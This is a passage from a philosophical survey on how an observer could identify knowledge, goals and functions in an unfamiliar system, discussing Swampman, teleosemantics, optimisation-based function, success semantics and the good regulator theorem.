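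Defenders can answer that when they say a heart is supposed to pump, they mean only that selection favoured hearts for pumping, not that hearts ought to pump. On that reading, selection is a stand-in for a goal. It picks out one predicate from the many that a thing satisfies or fails, without anyone wanting the predicate to hold. Selection also need not work towards a particular kind of creature. In the ruff, a wading bird, selection maintains three types of male, one of which looks like a female and makes up about 1 per cent of the males.

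However, the function that selection gives a trait can differ from the creature's own goal. The kimu climb the hill to see red, whatever selection favoured the habit for. A couple who use contraception may be doing what they intend, even if selection favoured their desires because they once led to children. If we say that the couple have failed, we are judging them by their ancestors' success and not by their own goals.

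Selection is also hard to detect from inside the shipping container. Demski remarks that a thing's purpose is useful to know even though it isn't a "physical" fact, while Garson thinks that functions are as much a part of nature as gravity. Their views may differ less than they seem to, since the history that gives a part its function is physical but can no longer be examined. Flint's observer could map every atom of the frog and still not know whether the pellet had fooled it. If lightning assembled an identical frog, the new frog's signals would have no selected functions, and so no content.

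## Swampman and functions without a history

The frog that lightning assembled is a variation on a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning struck. The lightning reduced his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turned the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

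Philosophers often use Swampman to argue against theories like teleosemantics:

1. Swampman would have thoughts from the moment he appeared.
2. If the content of thoughts depended on their history, he wouldn't have any.
3. So the content of thoughts doesn't depend on their history.

Davidson drew the opposite conclusion. He held that Swampman couldn't recognise anyone, having never met anyone, and couldn't mean anything by "house", having never learned the word. In 1984 Millikan had said much the same about an accidental double, but for a different reason. As she explains in *On Swampkinds*, her contribution to a 1996 symposium on the case, she was concerned about the copy's lack of ancestors, rather than its lack of learning, which concerned Davidson. Davidson allowed that Swampman might come to have thoughts after enough dealings with the world, but experience couldn't give him the ancestors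 he lacks.

The answer matters in practice to Flint's observer. If a thing's present structure alone determines what its parts are for, she might be able to work out what its states represent without knowing its past.

### Whether Swampman thinks

Papineau defends history-based theories but admits that the case against them is strong. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), he doubts that a swamp copy of himself could think about his wife, whom it had never met. But it would seem odd to deny that the copy could represent the wetness of the water it was standing in.

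A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, once asked Papineau whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau recalls first thinking that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs or desires. But most people who eat beef think cows are conscious too. They object to killing creatures that make plans and form relationships, which a creature without beliefs or desires can't do. Papineau agreed that eating Swampman would be wrong. This is good evidence that we would treat Swampman as a thinker, but it doesn't show what thinking is.

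Millikan argues that Swampman wouldn't think at all. She defines a "real kind" as a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about many of them by studying a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs copy their genes from a common stock and selection removes most harmful changes. You and Davidson belong to a real kind for this sort of reason. Davidson and Swampman belong to another, because their atoms have the same arrangement, but it doesn't follow that you and Swampman belong to a real kind together. We can predict that Swampman's mouth will water at the smell of food, but only because he is a copy of Davidson, not because he is human.

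She adds that nothing in Swampman's body works properly or improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

Her account of kinds gives a good reason not to call Swampman human, but less clearly a reason to deny him thoughts, since creatures from another planet might think without being human. Her argument depends more on the soup example. If only history can make thinking, rather than soup, the brain's function, then Swampman's brain has no function that could make a thought true or false. But whether only history can do this is the point in dispute.

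### Water and XYZ

Papineau replied in 2001 that Swampman is irrelevant because he is imaginary. Chemists discovered that the clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid in our rivers is H₂O. Imagining a world where a different chemical, XYZ, fills the rivers and quenches thirst just as well doesn't refute them, because they were describing our world. Similarly, teleosemanticists claim that in our world the states that play the role of beliefs are states with a history of selection. A few real swamp people might count as exceptions, but a large number would show that the theory is false.

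This version of the theory can accept that Swampman has beliefs. If "belief" refers to whatever plays the role of beliefs in the world we are imagining, he has them. We may also care morally about a state's role rather than its history, which would explain why we shouldn't eat him. The reply defends the theory but makes history seem less important. Papineau answers that history helps us understand what we have. Someone who uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel will understand its quirks better after learning that it was once a bicycle. He admits that a person who already knew all its causal powers would learn nothing more about them from its past. This suggests that history is evidence of what a state does rather than part of what the state is.

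Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that beliefs aren't like water. "H₂O" and "the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth" both describe water, but only being H₂O explains why it behaves as it does. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain how beliefs work now, since Swampman's states work the same way without it.

Papineau replied in 2022 that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features keep occurring together. Sophisticated eyes have evolved independently dozens of times. Animals that represent their surroundings tend to share features such as recognising a leopard from different angles and adjusting their responses through learning. They share these features because selection favoured animals that suited their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau concludes that representation consists in this history, and that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

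The explanation of the shared features is convincing, but it may not tell us what makes each case a case of representation. Papineau compares representation to being an aerial insectivore, a category that includes swallows, bats and dragonflies. Selection explains why these animals tend to have acute senses and large mouths, and he holds that nothing is an aerial insectivore without such a history of selection. But if lightning produced a swallow that spent the summer catching flies in the air, it would be strange to say it wasn't an aerial insectivore.

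Dismissing Swampman as imaginary is also less helpful in the Game of Life, where Flint set his second version of the problem. Anyone can choose any starting grid, so a complicated pattern without a past isn't unusual there. Some patterns can't have a past, because no earlier grid leads to them under the rules. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, thinks that dismissing the case as fictitious fails even for biology, and offers a similar argument that doesn't need an invented creature.

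### Two kinds of optimisation

Demski's definition says that a symbol means what something has optimised it to reflect, and the optimiser need not be natural selection. He said the definition would give Swampman's thoughts a meaning, because we can still understand them well as optimised to match the world. A commenter, James Diacoumis, objected that nothing had optimised them. If it is merely useful to describe Swampman's thoughts *as if* something had optimised them, their content no longer comes from optimisation.

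The next day Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, distinguished historical from structural optimisation. A thing is historically optimised for a purpose if something in its past selected or shaped it for that purpose. It is structurally optimised for a purpose if we can predict its features well by assuming it serves that purpose, whatever its past. Swampman's heart is structurally but not historically optimised for pumping blood.

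Demski regards the choice between historical and structural optimisation as open, and both options have drawbacks. With historical optimisation, Swampman's first thoughts refer to nothing. Demski could accept this, partly because Swampman's brain would soon begin correcting his thoughts as he looked around, which would also count as optimisation. A history-based theory also needs an account of where purposes begin. A hammer gets its purpose from people and people get theirs from evolution, so every purpose seems to depend on an earlier one. With structural optimisation, purposes can build up gradually from processes that arose by chance.

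Structural optimisation implies that some accidents have meaning. Atoms of gas pass through so many arrangements, in so many places, that somewhere they will briefly form the symbols "1+1=2". Demski argues that supposing a purpose is an excellent way to predict that patch of gas at that moment, even though it is a bad way to predict gas in general.

He isn't sure that we should look at the patch of gas in isolation, and a rough calculation suggests why this matters. Suppose a patch spells out the sum by chance once in 2⁴⁰ patches. Assuming that the symbols have a purpose could then shorten our description of that patch by up to about 40 bits. But we would expect to search about 2⁴⁰ patches to find it, and specifying which one we mean takes about 40 bits. Including that address makes the description as long as before. If Swampman turns up at Davidson's house, we don't need an address, so assuming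 that he has purposes still shortens his description. But the same is true of the gas if it happens to drift past someone's window, so whether the symbols mean anything would depend on how an observer came across them.

Diacoumis prefers to exclude the gas by requiring a producer and a user for each state, as Millikan does. The gas has neither, so its symbols have only the meaning a reader gives them. Swampman has both, and Diacoumis thinks this is enough for content, even though nothing selected them.

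This deals with the gas but creates a problem for the chart that sank with its ship. If chance produced an identical sheet beside it on the seabed, neither sheet would now have a producer or a user. Diacoumis would have to either deny that the real chart has content of its own or distinguish the two sheets by their past. He also admits that his view may not determine which user matters. In a swamp frog, the signal moves the tongue, and that movement catches a fly, uses energy and reveals the frog to a nearby snake. Selection picked out one of these effects in ordinary frogs, but the arrangement of the parts doesn't obviously pick out any.

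### Hearts and driftwood

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana Kumar, Steve Petersen and John Wentworth (2024) look for the source of "supposed to" in a thing's present structure. A swamp heart would pump just as well as a heart that evolved. Kumar thinks evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist, but he wants to know what about a heart gives it a function.

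Petersen suggested a test case in which someone spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a nearly solid sphere. Wentworth said that the pile would have the function of fitting together even if the sea had washed the pieces up in one place by chance. His reason is that the shortest description of some things is a program of the form "find whatever scores highest on this objective, within these constraints". The more bits this saves compared with programs that don't search for a highest score, the better we can model the thing as optimised for the objective. The saving shrinks if the pieces drift apart, so there needn't be a sharp point at which the function disappears.

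This idea allows something without a history to count as damaged, an advantage the three don't discuss. If a swamp heart has a torn valve, the shortest description may still be "a good pump, except for this valve". Under a history-free theory that identified functions with what a part can do now, the valve would not count as an exception.

But the test also seems to include too much. Water in a hollow settles as low as it can, so "find the lowest arrangement" is a short description of a puddle. Wentworth points out that much of physics has this form, and he would count only how much a description is shortened beyond what our background knowledge already allows. Adding that the puddle is trying to lie low doesn't help someone who understands gravity, though someone who doesn't might credit the puddle with a purpose. Wentworth and Kumar accept that observers with different knowledge may find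 different functions, and Kumar likes that the measure is objective once the observer's starting point is fixed.

So far the measure depends on what the observer knows, not on what she wants. But Petersen began to doubt that it captured what "supposed to" means. A torn valve departs from the best description of a heart, but a wrong dot also departs from the bars in Dennett's pictures, and the dot hasn't failed at anything. Kumar suggested that things that work for something we care about are supposed to go on working. This distinguishes the valve from the dot, but by referring to our goals.

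### What a part contributes

Biologists often explain what an organ does without considering its evolution, and Robert Cummins turned this practice into a theory in 1975. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity we want to explain in a larger system. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body moves material around. Philosophers call these role functions, and Swampman's heart has one as soon as it starts beating.

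The heart's thumping also has a function if we want to explain how a doctor can diagnose a patient with a stethoscope. Valerie Hardcastle accepts this kind of result. Stroking a baby's palm can make its chin twitch, which is an accident of wiring, but she holds that the twitch has the function of indicating how the brain is developing, because medical researchers use it for that. On her account, a function doesn't require a history, but the researchers' goals determine what the functions are.

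Christopher Boorse counts only contributions to the system's own goals as functions. His definition of a goal needs no history and is close to goal-directedness in the minimal sense. Functions then no longer depend on the researcher's choice, but by this definition the ball on the hill has a goal, and its roundness has the function of helping it reach the bottom. Boorse's account of functions depends on an account of goals, so it can't be used to avoid one.

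The organisational account of Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) looks more promising. It defines a part's function as what the part contributes to maintaining the system that maintains it. Pumping is a function of the heart because it keeps alive the body that sustains the heart. The thumping sound makes no such contribution, so it is not a function. Swampman's heart would have a function almost at once, perhaps after a few seconds in which heart and body had kept each other going. An observer could test for this mutual dependence by stopping one part and watching the rest.

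The loop gives a reason for choosing pumping over thumping that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, because pumping helps explain why the heart is still there. But the standard is again the survival of a system, which raises the same difficulties as it did for viability. A Pacific salmon's reproductive organs don't keep the salmon alive. A defender can say that they help maintain a larger system that includes the next generation, but then we need a reason to draw the boundary there. And a heart that has stopped for good no longer contributes anything, so it isn't clear why it still has a function that it fails to perform.

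### Whether history comes back in

Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* (2019) that theories of this sort can't account for failure without bringing history back. He doesn't examine the account of Mossio and colleagues, though he counts some other organisational theories as historical. His main targets are Cummins, Boorse and a theory on which a part's function is its tendency to improve an organism's fitness in its natural habitat. He thinks a theory should distinguish functions from accidents, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses, and allow for parts that malfunction.

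For Cummins, a function is a capacity, so a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping and can't malfunction. His followers usually say that a heart is faulty if it can't do what other hearts do. But if every heart failed at once, none would be unusual, so none would be faulty. Boorse avoids a similar result by counting what has been typical over a long period, perhaps millennia, and Garson replies that this relies on history. He thinks the idea of a "natural habitat" does too. If the Arctic ice melted suddenly, we would still say for a while that ice was the polar bear's natural habitat, presumably because polar bears had recently thrived there.

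We could also say that a part malfunctions when it doesn't do what we want. Garson answers that most people would prefer childbirth to be painless, but the pain isn't a malfunction. We would have to restrict the rule to what we can reasonably expect, and he thinks those expectations rest on how bodies have usually worked. He accepts that one rival, Bence Nanay's modal theory, doesn't depend on history. On that theory, a part's function depends on what it does in nearby possible worlds, and our explanatory interests determine which worlds are nearby. But the theory implies that most Pacific Islanders have a dysfunction because they can't digest milk, which biologists don't believe.

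Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson has misread Boorse and Cummins. Boorse uses the past to define "normal", not "function". One could define a normal philosopher in the same way without making "philosopher" a historical term. Boorse and Cummins both say that a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, and Paul Davies, who developed Cummins's view, says that natural traits can only disappoint our expectations. Conley concludes that Garson begs the question if he insists that a definition of function must itself explain malfunction. Functions need only explain, together with other ideas, why we call some organs faulty. Conley allows that history may be one of those other ideas.

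He seems to be right about what Boorse and Cummins meant, but his reply does little to help a theory of content. Teleosemantics appealed to functions to explain how a frog could be wrong. A swamp frog's visual system has present capacities to respond to flies and to pellets. We can call the response to a pellet an error if we have already chosen feeding as the capacity to explain. We can't appeal to what is normal for such frogs, because this is the only one there has ever been. If we appeal to our expectations, we are supplying the standard of error ourselves.

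In *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, Garson accepts an even more surprising consequence of his view, that your accidental double would have a heart that pumps blood but no mechanism *for* pumping it.

### Functions from deployment

Several philosophers have argued that training gives states inside AI models their functions, much as natural selection does for animals. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) instead proposes the system's "deployment function" as the source. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word.

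A part of the system has a deployment function if it contributes to the function of the whole, even if the engineers don't know that the part exists. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming the structures was the minerals' function. In the same way, a state in a neural network could have the function of carrying information about grapefruit, and it would misrepresent if it failed.

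Functions from training also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. The paper argues for deployment functions because researchers who study the inside of a model usually want to explain how its parts help or hinder the tasks they use it for now, and training may have shaped those parts for something else.

This is a sensible reason, but it makes content depend explicitly on people's goals. One company might use a model to forecast elections while another uses a copy to write political fiction, and identical states in the two copies could then have different contents. The intentions of the people who deploy a system must also get their content from somewhere else, so the proposal can't be extended to every mind.

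Like Shea's account, it would also probably miss the robot vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology, which does nothing to help clean floors.

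## Knowledge as what makes action succeed

The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner worries about what it could do with a model of people, regardless of its intended job. This suggests defining knowledge by what it enables a system to achieve. Flint tries this in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, where his fourth proposal is that knowledge is whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. He had judged his earlier definitions by this standard informally, and now he tries to make it exact. The definition refers to goals explicitly, but we might still learn from it what knowledge adds to a goal.

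### Betting on a position

Flint's first example is a computer that has to send a message to a satellite. It scans the sky for radio signals and combines many noisy readings into an estimate of the satellite's position, but it has only enough power to transmit once. At the start it has a good chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is, say 90 per cent for each of a hundred positions, because it still has time to look. Just before it transmits, the computer has settled on one position. It will almost certainly succeed if the satellite is there and fail if the satellite is anywhere else.

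The computer's performance has come to depend more heavily on how things are, even though we usually think of knowledge as making us more flexible. Flint describes this as a gradual commitment to a more specific state of the world. The idea leaves room for error, since a computer can be just as committed to the wrong patch of sky as to the right one. But calling the patch wrong assumes that the computer is trying to reach the satellite. If its job were to send a test signal that the satellite wouldn't pick up, the same settings would succeed at ninety-nine positions and fail at one.

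In another of Flint's examples, someone from a community without technology learns to use a search engine. This makes it much easier for them to find food, housing and health care, but only because search engines give mostly accurate answers. Flint points out that search engines could be wrong in far more ways than they could be right. If we gave every possible world equal weight, learning to use one might therefore look like a loss. The skill is useful because our world is one of the few possible worlds where search engines are mostly accurate.

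### Swapping the bend

Flint turns this dependence into a test by imagining a go-kart whose computer uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and plan its steering. Just as the kart enters a right-hand bend, we freeze the world and replace the bend with a left-hand one. The computer needs a few observations to detect the change, and by then it has partly committed to turning right, so it will take the left-hand bend worse than if it had approached it normally.

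A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. It does this whether or not we swap the bends.

The general test is to move an agent without warning into another environment and compare its performance with what it would have been if the agent had been there from the start. Write S(e, f) for how well an agent performs in environment f when it arrives from environment e. Its knowledge of e is then the average, over many environments f that resemble e, of

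S(f, f) − S(e, f)

Suppose the modelling kart takes a left-hand bend in 10 seconds if it approaches normally and in 14 seconds after a swap, while the simple kart takes 20 seconds either way. The swap slows the modelling kart by 4 seconds but doesn't slow the simple kart, so only the modelling kart has knowledge of the bend it was approaching.

If we give the simple kart a hard drive that stores everything its sensors detect, it still scores zero on this measure, because the recording has no effect on the steering. The same data recorder was a counterexample to the measures based on shared information.

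The test misses knowledge that remains useful after the move. A kart that has learned how its tyres grip wet tarmac benefits from that knowledge on either bend. A vacuum cleaner with an excellent theory of human psychology might do just as well in a different household, so the test would not detect the theory. To detect it, an observer would have to move the vacuum cleaner somewhere people thought differently.

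The test can also be met where there is no knowledge. The water in a pothole would fit any other hole just as well, but once it freezes, it fits only that pothole. If we moved the ice to a second pothole, it would fit worse than water that had frozen there, so by this test the water learned about the first pothole as it froze. Flint applies the test to agents, which rules out the ice, but someone looking into the shipping container would already need to know which things were agents. We could avoid mentioning performance by counting any change in behaviour, for better or worse. That wouldn't exclude the ice either, and a kart that had picked up a nail on the last bend would also count as having learned something.

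### The chart nobody used

Flint gives up the definition because of the example of an accurate chart that sinks with its ship. Nobody steers by the chart while the surveyors are drawing it, so moving the ship to another coast wouldn't reveal that the chart existed. Yet anyone aboard could see the surveyors drawing an accurate chart. Flint concludes that we should be able to recognise knowledge that nobody uses, or at least understand why we can't.

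One reply to Flint was that we call the chart knowledge because we expect someone to be able to read it. An observer who looked only at its atoms would sometimes get strange results, and would do better to model the surroundings and ask who might read it. This probably explains well why we talk about charts as we do. But whether an object contains knowledge would then depend on who else is around. Nobody could read the clay tablets in the Greek script Linear B for about three thousand years, until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. It seems more natural to say that the tablets recorded the palaces' stores of oil and wool throughout that time than to say that they started recording them again in 1952.

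Another commenter thought that Flint was using "containing knowledge" in two senses. The first is how much knowledge is in a region, whether or not anyone can get at it, and the second is how easily a particular agent can extract it. Flint used the first to credit the sunken chart with knowledge and the second to deny it to the recording kart. The commenter argued that we should count both or neither, since we could find accurate recordings by opening the hard drive just as we could find an accurate chart by boarding the ship, although the recordings would take more computation to use.

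That seems right as a criticism of Flint's two verdicts, but it doesn't supply a measure for the first sense. The obvious candidate, shared information, also counts the traces in the computer's casing.

### A helmsman and his destination

Chloe Thompson made the definition relative to an agent. A region R contains knowledge about X that is accessible to an agent A to the extent that A can adjust its behaviour to X by observing R instead of X. For example, a helmsman can adjust course to the coast by looking at a chart.

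Thompson then tried to state this without relying on words like "agent" and "observe". On her version, A responds to R if changing R would change what A does. A uses the knowledge in R about X if it responds to R and there is some target set T, such as the outcomes in which the ship reaches a certain village on time, that meets three conditions:

- If A didn't respond to R, fewer starting conditions would lead to T.
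- If A responded to X as well as R, few more starting conditions would lead to T.
- If A didn't respond to R, responding to X would make many more starting conditions lead to T.

Suppose that, across 100 combinations of wind, tide and starting point, the helmsman reaches the village in 20 with neither the chart nor a view of the coast, in 85 with only the view, in 90 with only the chart, and in 92 with both. The chart contains knowledge about the coast because it can almost entirely replace the view. A compass might raise the 20 to 50, but seeing the coast would still help a great deal, so the compass doesn't contain knowledge about the coast. A false chart that leads him onto the reef doesn't either, even if we choose "the ship is on the reef" as the target set, because seeing the coast would make that outcome less likely.

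This is a careful definition of use, but Thompson also wanted to include knowledge that nobody is using. She suggested that R contains accessible knowledge if some small change, such as bringing the chart aboard, would cause A to use it. But she noticed that a helmsman on the other side of the world, bound for another port, wouldn't use the chart even if he had it. We would have to change his goal, which is a change to the helmsman himself, and she took the definition no further.

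One could vary the helmsman's destination while keeping everything else about him the same, including his ability to read charts. The chart would then count as knowledge, and a rock from the beach wouldn't, because he can't read the rock no matter where he is going. This also preserves a sensible result of Thompson's approach. She thought 10,000 hours of film taken from ships would contain some accessible knowledge of the coast, but less than a chart, because the helmsman couldn't steer by the film while he was still working through it.

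But to change only the helmsman's destination, we have to know which part of him is his goal. This is easy when we can order him to a new port. It is much harder with an unfamiliar machine in the shipping container, because changing its circuits might alter its goal, its knowledge of the coast, or both.

### Worlds one cannot tell apart

John Wentworth suggested a model from economics that treats information as a constraint. Imagine a medieval smith who chooses in advance what he will do in every possible world. His budget limits his choices, and so does the number of ploughs he can make from a given amount of iron. His ignorance limits them too, because he must act in the same way in any worlds he can't tell apart. If a(w) is his action in world w, then

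a(w₁) = a(w₂) whenever he can't distinguish w₁ from w₂

Suppose a blacksmith makes ploughs from two equally common kinds of iron, which look alike but need different treatment. A plough lasts ten years if he treats the iron correctly and two years if he doesn't. Without more information, he must treat all his iron alike, so his ploughs last six years on average. If someone gives him a piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind of iron, he can treat both correctly, and the average rises to ten years.

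The extra four years benefit the smith only if he wants durable ploughs, but what he wants is not part of the constraint. With two treatments, he has two plans without the paper and four with it, even if he is trying to make ploughs that break. Of all the replies to Flint, this one comes closest to separating an agent's knowledge from its goals. It also allows for knowledge the smith never uses, since he can have a plan available without choosing it.

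The number of plans doesn't distinguish helpful from unhelpful knowledge, though. The mechanical arm's two records both sort the object's eight places into four pairs, so they make the same number of plans available, but only the record of neighbouring places lets the arm get the object every time. Like shared information, the model leaves out learning by calculation, since the answer to a sum is the same in every possible world. The sunken chart remains a problem because it doesn't change what anyone on land can do.

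### The chicken and the caterpillar

Philosophers had used successful action to define what a belief is about long before Flint used it to define knowledge. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey considers a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. He suggests that when we say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, we might mean only that its behavior is useful if they are poisonous and not otherwise. More generally, any actions that are useful exactly when p is true might count as a belief that p. Ramsey offers this account only for simple beliefs, and then discusses beliefs that people express in words.

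Something is useful only for some purpose. The chicken's caution may save its life, but it doesn't help a farmer who wants the caterpillars off his cabbages.

In 1990 Jamie Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs and replaced usefulness with the satisfaction of the agent's own desires, much as in Papineau's account of belief. Whyte defined a belief's truth condition as whatever guarantees that, when the belief and any desire together cause an action, the action fulfils that desire (discussed in *Success semantics*, Nanay 2012). Suppose a woman believes that the biscuits are in the cupboard. If she wants a biscuit, she opens the cupboard, and if she wants to keep the biscuits from her son, she locks it. Both actions will work if the biscuits are there, so that is her belief's truth condition.

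Because Whyte's theory applies to any desire, a person's desires can change without changing the content of her belief. That is an advantage over the viability measure, on which the same knowledge about poisons has positive or negative value depending on whether she wants to live.

The woman must also be right about where the kitchen is, but a defender can allow for this by comparing whole sets of beliefs, as Papineau does. Obstacles that she has no beliefs about are harder to deal with. If the cupboard is locked and she doesn't know it, she won't get a biscuit even though all her relevant beliefs are true. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this belief is false when the cupboard is locked. Nanay argues that the reply fails whichever way we understand this extra belief. If it is supposed to be a belief that people need in order to act,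 the reply is wrong, because people can act without thinking about obstacles, or when they think they have only a chance of succeeding. If it is defined as whatever belief would guarantee success once added to the others, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

Nanay therefore returns to Ramsey's more modest claim. He applies the theory only to the states that immediately guide an action, which are more likely to guide it well when they are correct. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, also considers the main problems of success semantics unsolved.

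### The circle

Even if we set obstacles aside, Whyte's definition explains belief by means of desire, and it is natural to explain desire in the same way by means of belief. Together, the two explanations form a circle:

1. A belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it causes will satisfy the agent's desires.
2. So we can't work out what an agent believes until we know what would satisfy its desires.
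3. A desire is satisfied by whatever outcome the actions it causes would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true.
4. So we can't work out what would satisfy an agent's desires until we know what it believes.
5. So if we start without knowing either, these explanations won't give us the content of any belief or desire.

Ramsey's chicken shows that this isn't just a matter of the order in which we explain things. The chicken avoids the caterpillars, perhaps because it wants to avoid poison and believes they are poisonous, or perhaps because it wants to avoid nourishment and believes they are nourishing. In each case the belief, if true, would make avoiding them a success, and the desire is for what avoiding them would achieve if the belief were true. Both descriptions satisfy the two definitions, and anyone who tries to infer a creature's goals from its behaviour faces the same choice.

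Whyte's answer in 1991 was that some basic desires get their content in another way. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, illustrates this with someone who wants chocolate and goes to the fridge. Getting chocolate makes the desire go away, and it also makes the person more likely to go to the fridge the next time the desire arises. Both effects are necessary, because sour milk may end someone's hunger without making them more likely to drink it again. Once we know what satisfies the basic desires, we can work out the content of the beliefs that combine with them, and then use those beliefs to work out the content of the remaining desires. The last step is needed for desires such as the desire to be cremated, since the person is dead by the time it is fulfilled and can't be rewarded.

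Chandler thinks the second step can't work. Whyte's definition of a belief's content refers to *any* desire the belief might combine with, so we need to know the content of all those desires before we can apply the definition. If the belief combines only with basic desires, we can find its content, but that won't help us find the content of any other desires. If it also combines with the desire to be cremated, we would need to know the content of that desire first.

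A defender could drop the word "any" and define beliefs using only basic desires, but the definition may then be difficult to extend beyond what people can taste and feel. Whyte noticed that someone who wants real cherries but can't distinguish them from imitations will be just as satisfied by the imitations, and just as likely to buy them again. He proposed that a desire is for whatever would still satisfy it in this way however much the person's senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what the person wants. The thesis *Success Semantics* starts instead from "immediate desires", whose content doesn't depend on any of the agent's other mental states. (The urge to scratch an itch might be an example.) The thesis also requires only that behaviour make an outcome more likely, not guarantee it.

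Reward appeals to Flint's observer because she could detect it without knowing what anyone wanted. She would look for a state that causes an action, an outcome that ends the state, and a greater tendency to repeat the action when the state returns. But high water behind an earth bank also fits this description. The water pours through a low point and floods the field below, which lowers the water behind the bank. The flow deepens the gap, so the river is more likely to take the same route the next time it rises. By this test, the high water wanted to reach the field. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a further condition for having a desire, even though reward was supposed to end the circle.

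In passages from *Inquiry* (1984) quoted in Stanley's *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, as dispositions to act. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Two things can be defined together without trouble, as "husband" and "wife" can, but Stalnaker's definitions fit the chicken that avoids nourishment as well as the chicken that avoids poison, so they need something more to choose between the two.

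Stalnaker uses the causes of a belief to determine what it is about. A belief that p is a state that, under optimal conditions, we are in only if p is true, and because p or something that entails p is true. If poison caused the chicken's state, the state is about poison. This breaks the circle, but it returns to an idea close to Dretske's signals and raises a similar problem about error. We have to decide which conditions are optimal, and they can't simply be the ones in which the creature gets what it wants.

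Stanley points out another problem. For Stalnaker, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so on this view they all have the same content, and anyone who knows that 0 = 0 knows all of mathematics. Stalnaker has replies, but they don't convince Stanley.

### Knowing a fact as a skill

An action can succeed by luck, as when the damaged frog happened to catch a fly. To define knowledge in terms of success, we therefore have to add a condition on how the state that guided the action arose.

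Piccinini and Hetherington hold in *Knowing That as Knowing How* that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how, which reverses Stanley's view that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their account, knowing that p requires knowing how to represent the fact that p, ground the representation in that fact, use it to guide action when needed, and store traces of it. Knowing that p also includes exercising these abilities. The grounding requirement excludes lucky guesses.

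The account is based on how brains work. For example, neighbouring groups of cells in parts of the visual cortex respond to neighbouring areas of the visual field, so the cells mirror the scene as well as carrying information about it. These brain states can also occur without their usual cause. The eye has no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, but the brain fills the gap by extrapolating from the surrounding area. To find out whether a state guides action, researchers remove or induce it and watch what the animal does.

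On this account, most knowledge is a matter of degree. Someone who sees a cat on a mat has a detailed model of the scene, including the cat's size, its position and what it might do next. This model can be more or less accurate. The sentence "The cat is on the mat" expresses one piece of this information, which is either true or false. Animals and infants have such models without the sentences, and Piccinini and Hetherington count these models as implicit knowledge of facts. They confine the account to basic knowledge of this sort and leave scientific theories and mathematics for later.

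The account explains unused knowledge well, at least in people. A retired sailor who remembers where the reef is could still steer around it, even if he never goes to sea again. The account gives the chart a lesser status, because a chart gets its content from its users, while a brain acquires content by interacting with the world. This matches how we normally speak, since we say that sailors know where the reef is and that charts show it.

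It may also cover the robot vacuum cleaner. Piccinini and Hetherington think ordinary computer processors handle data the same way whatever the data mean, but they allow that a computer might acquire some content of its own if it changes itself in response to its surroundings. If the robot formed its model of people this way, and the model was ready to guide its actions, the robot could know things about its owner before it used any of that knowledge.

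However, this doesn't build factual knowledge out of bare know-how such as the screw's. The listed skills are skills at handling representations, and Piccinini and Hetherington define a representational system partly by its *function* of mirroring things and guiding action. "When needed" also has to mean needed for some purpose. The retired sailor's memory can guide him around the reef if he wants a safe passage, or onto it if he wants to wreck the ship, and we can describe what he remembers without saying which he wants. But to test whether the memory is ready for use, we have to give him a goal.

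## Theorems that derive a model of the world from competence

Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove that a system which copes well enough with its surroundings must contain a model of them. Such a proof would infer knowledge from success, which an observer can measure. Sending the retired sailor to a single port reveals little about what he remembers, but if he can reach any harbour on the coast in any weather, he probably knows something about the coast.

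### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby made the best-known attempt in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They hoped their theorem would give brain science a theoretical basis, because a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival would have to form models of its environment.

The theorem concerns a system whose state S varies, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that the two jointly determine. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is as low as possible, so that the outcome varies as little as it can. They prove that the simplest regulator to achieve this chooses its action as a function of the system's state:

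R = h(S)

For example, suppose a greenhouse stays mild if the heater is on in cold weather and off in warm weather. A regulator that always keeps the greenhouse mild turns the heater on exactly when the weather is cold, so anyone who knows the weather can predict what the regulator will do.

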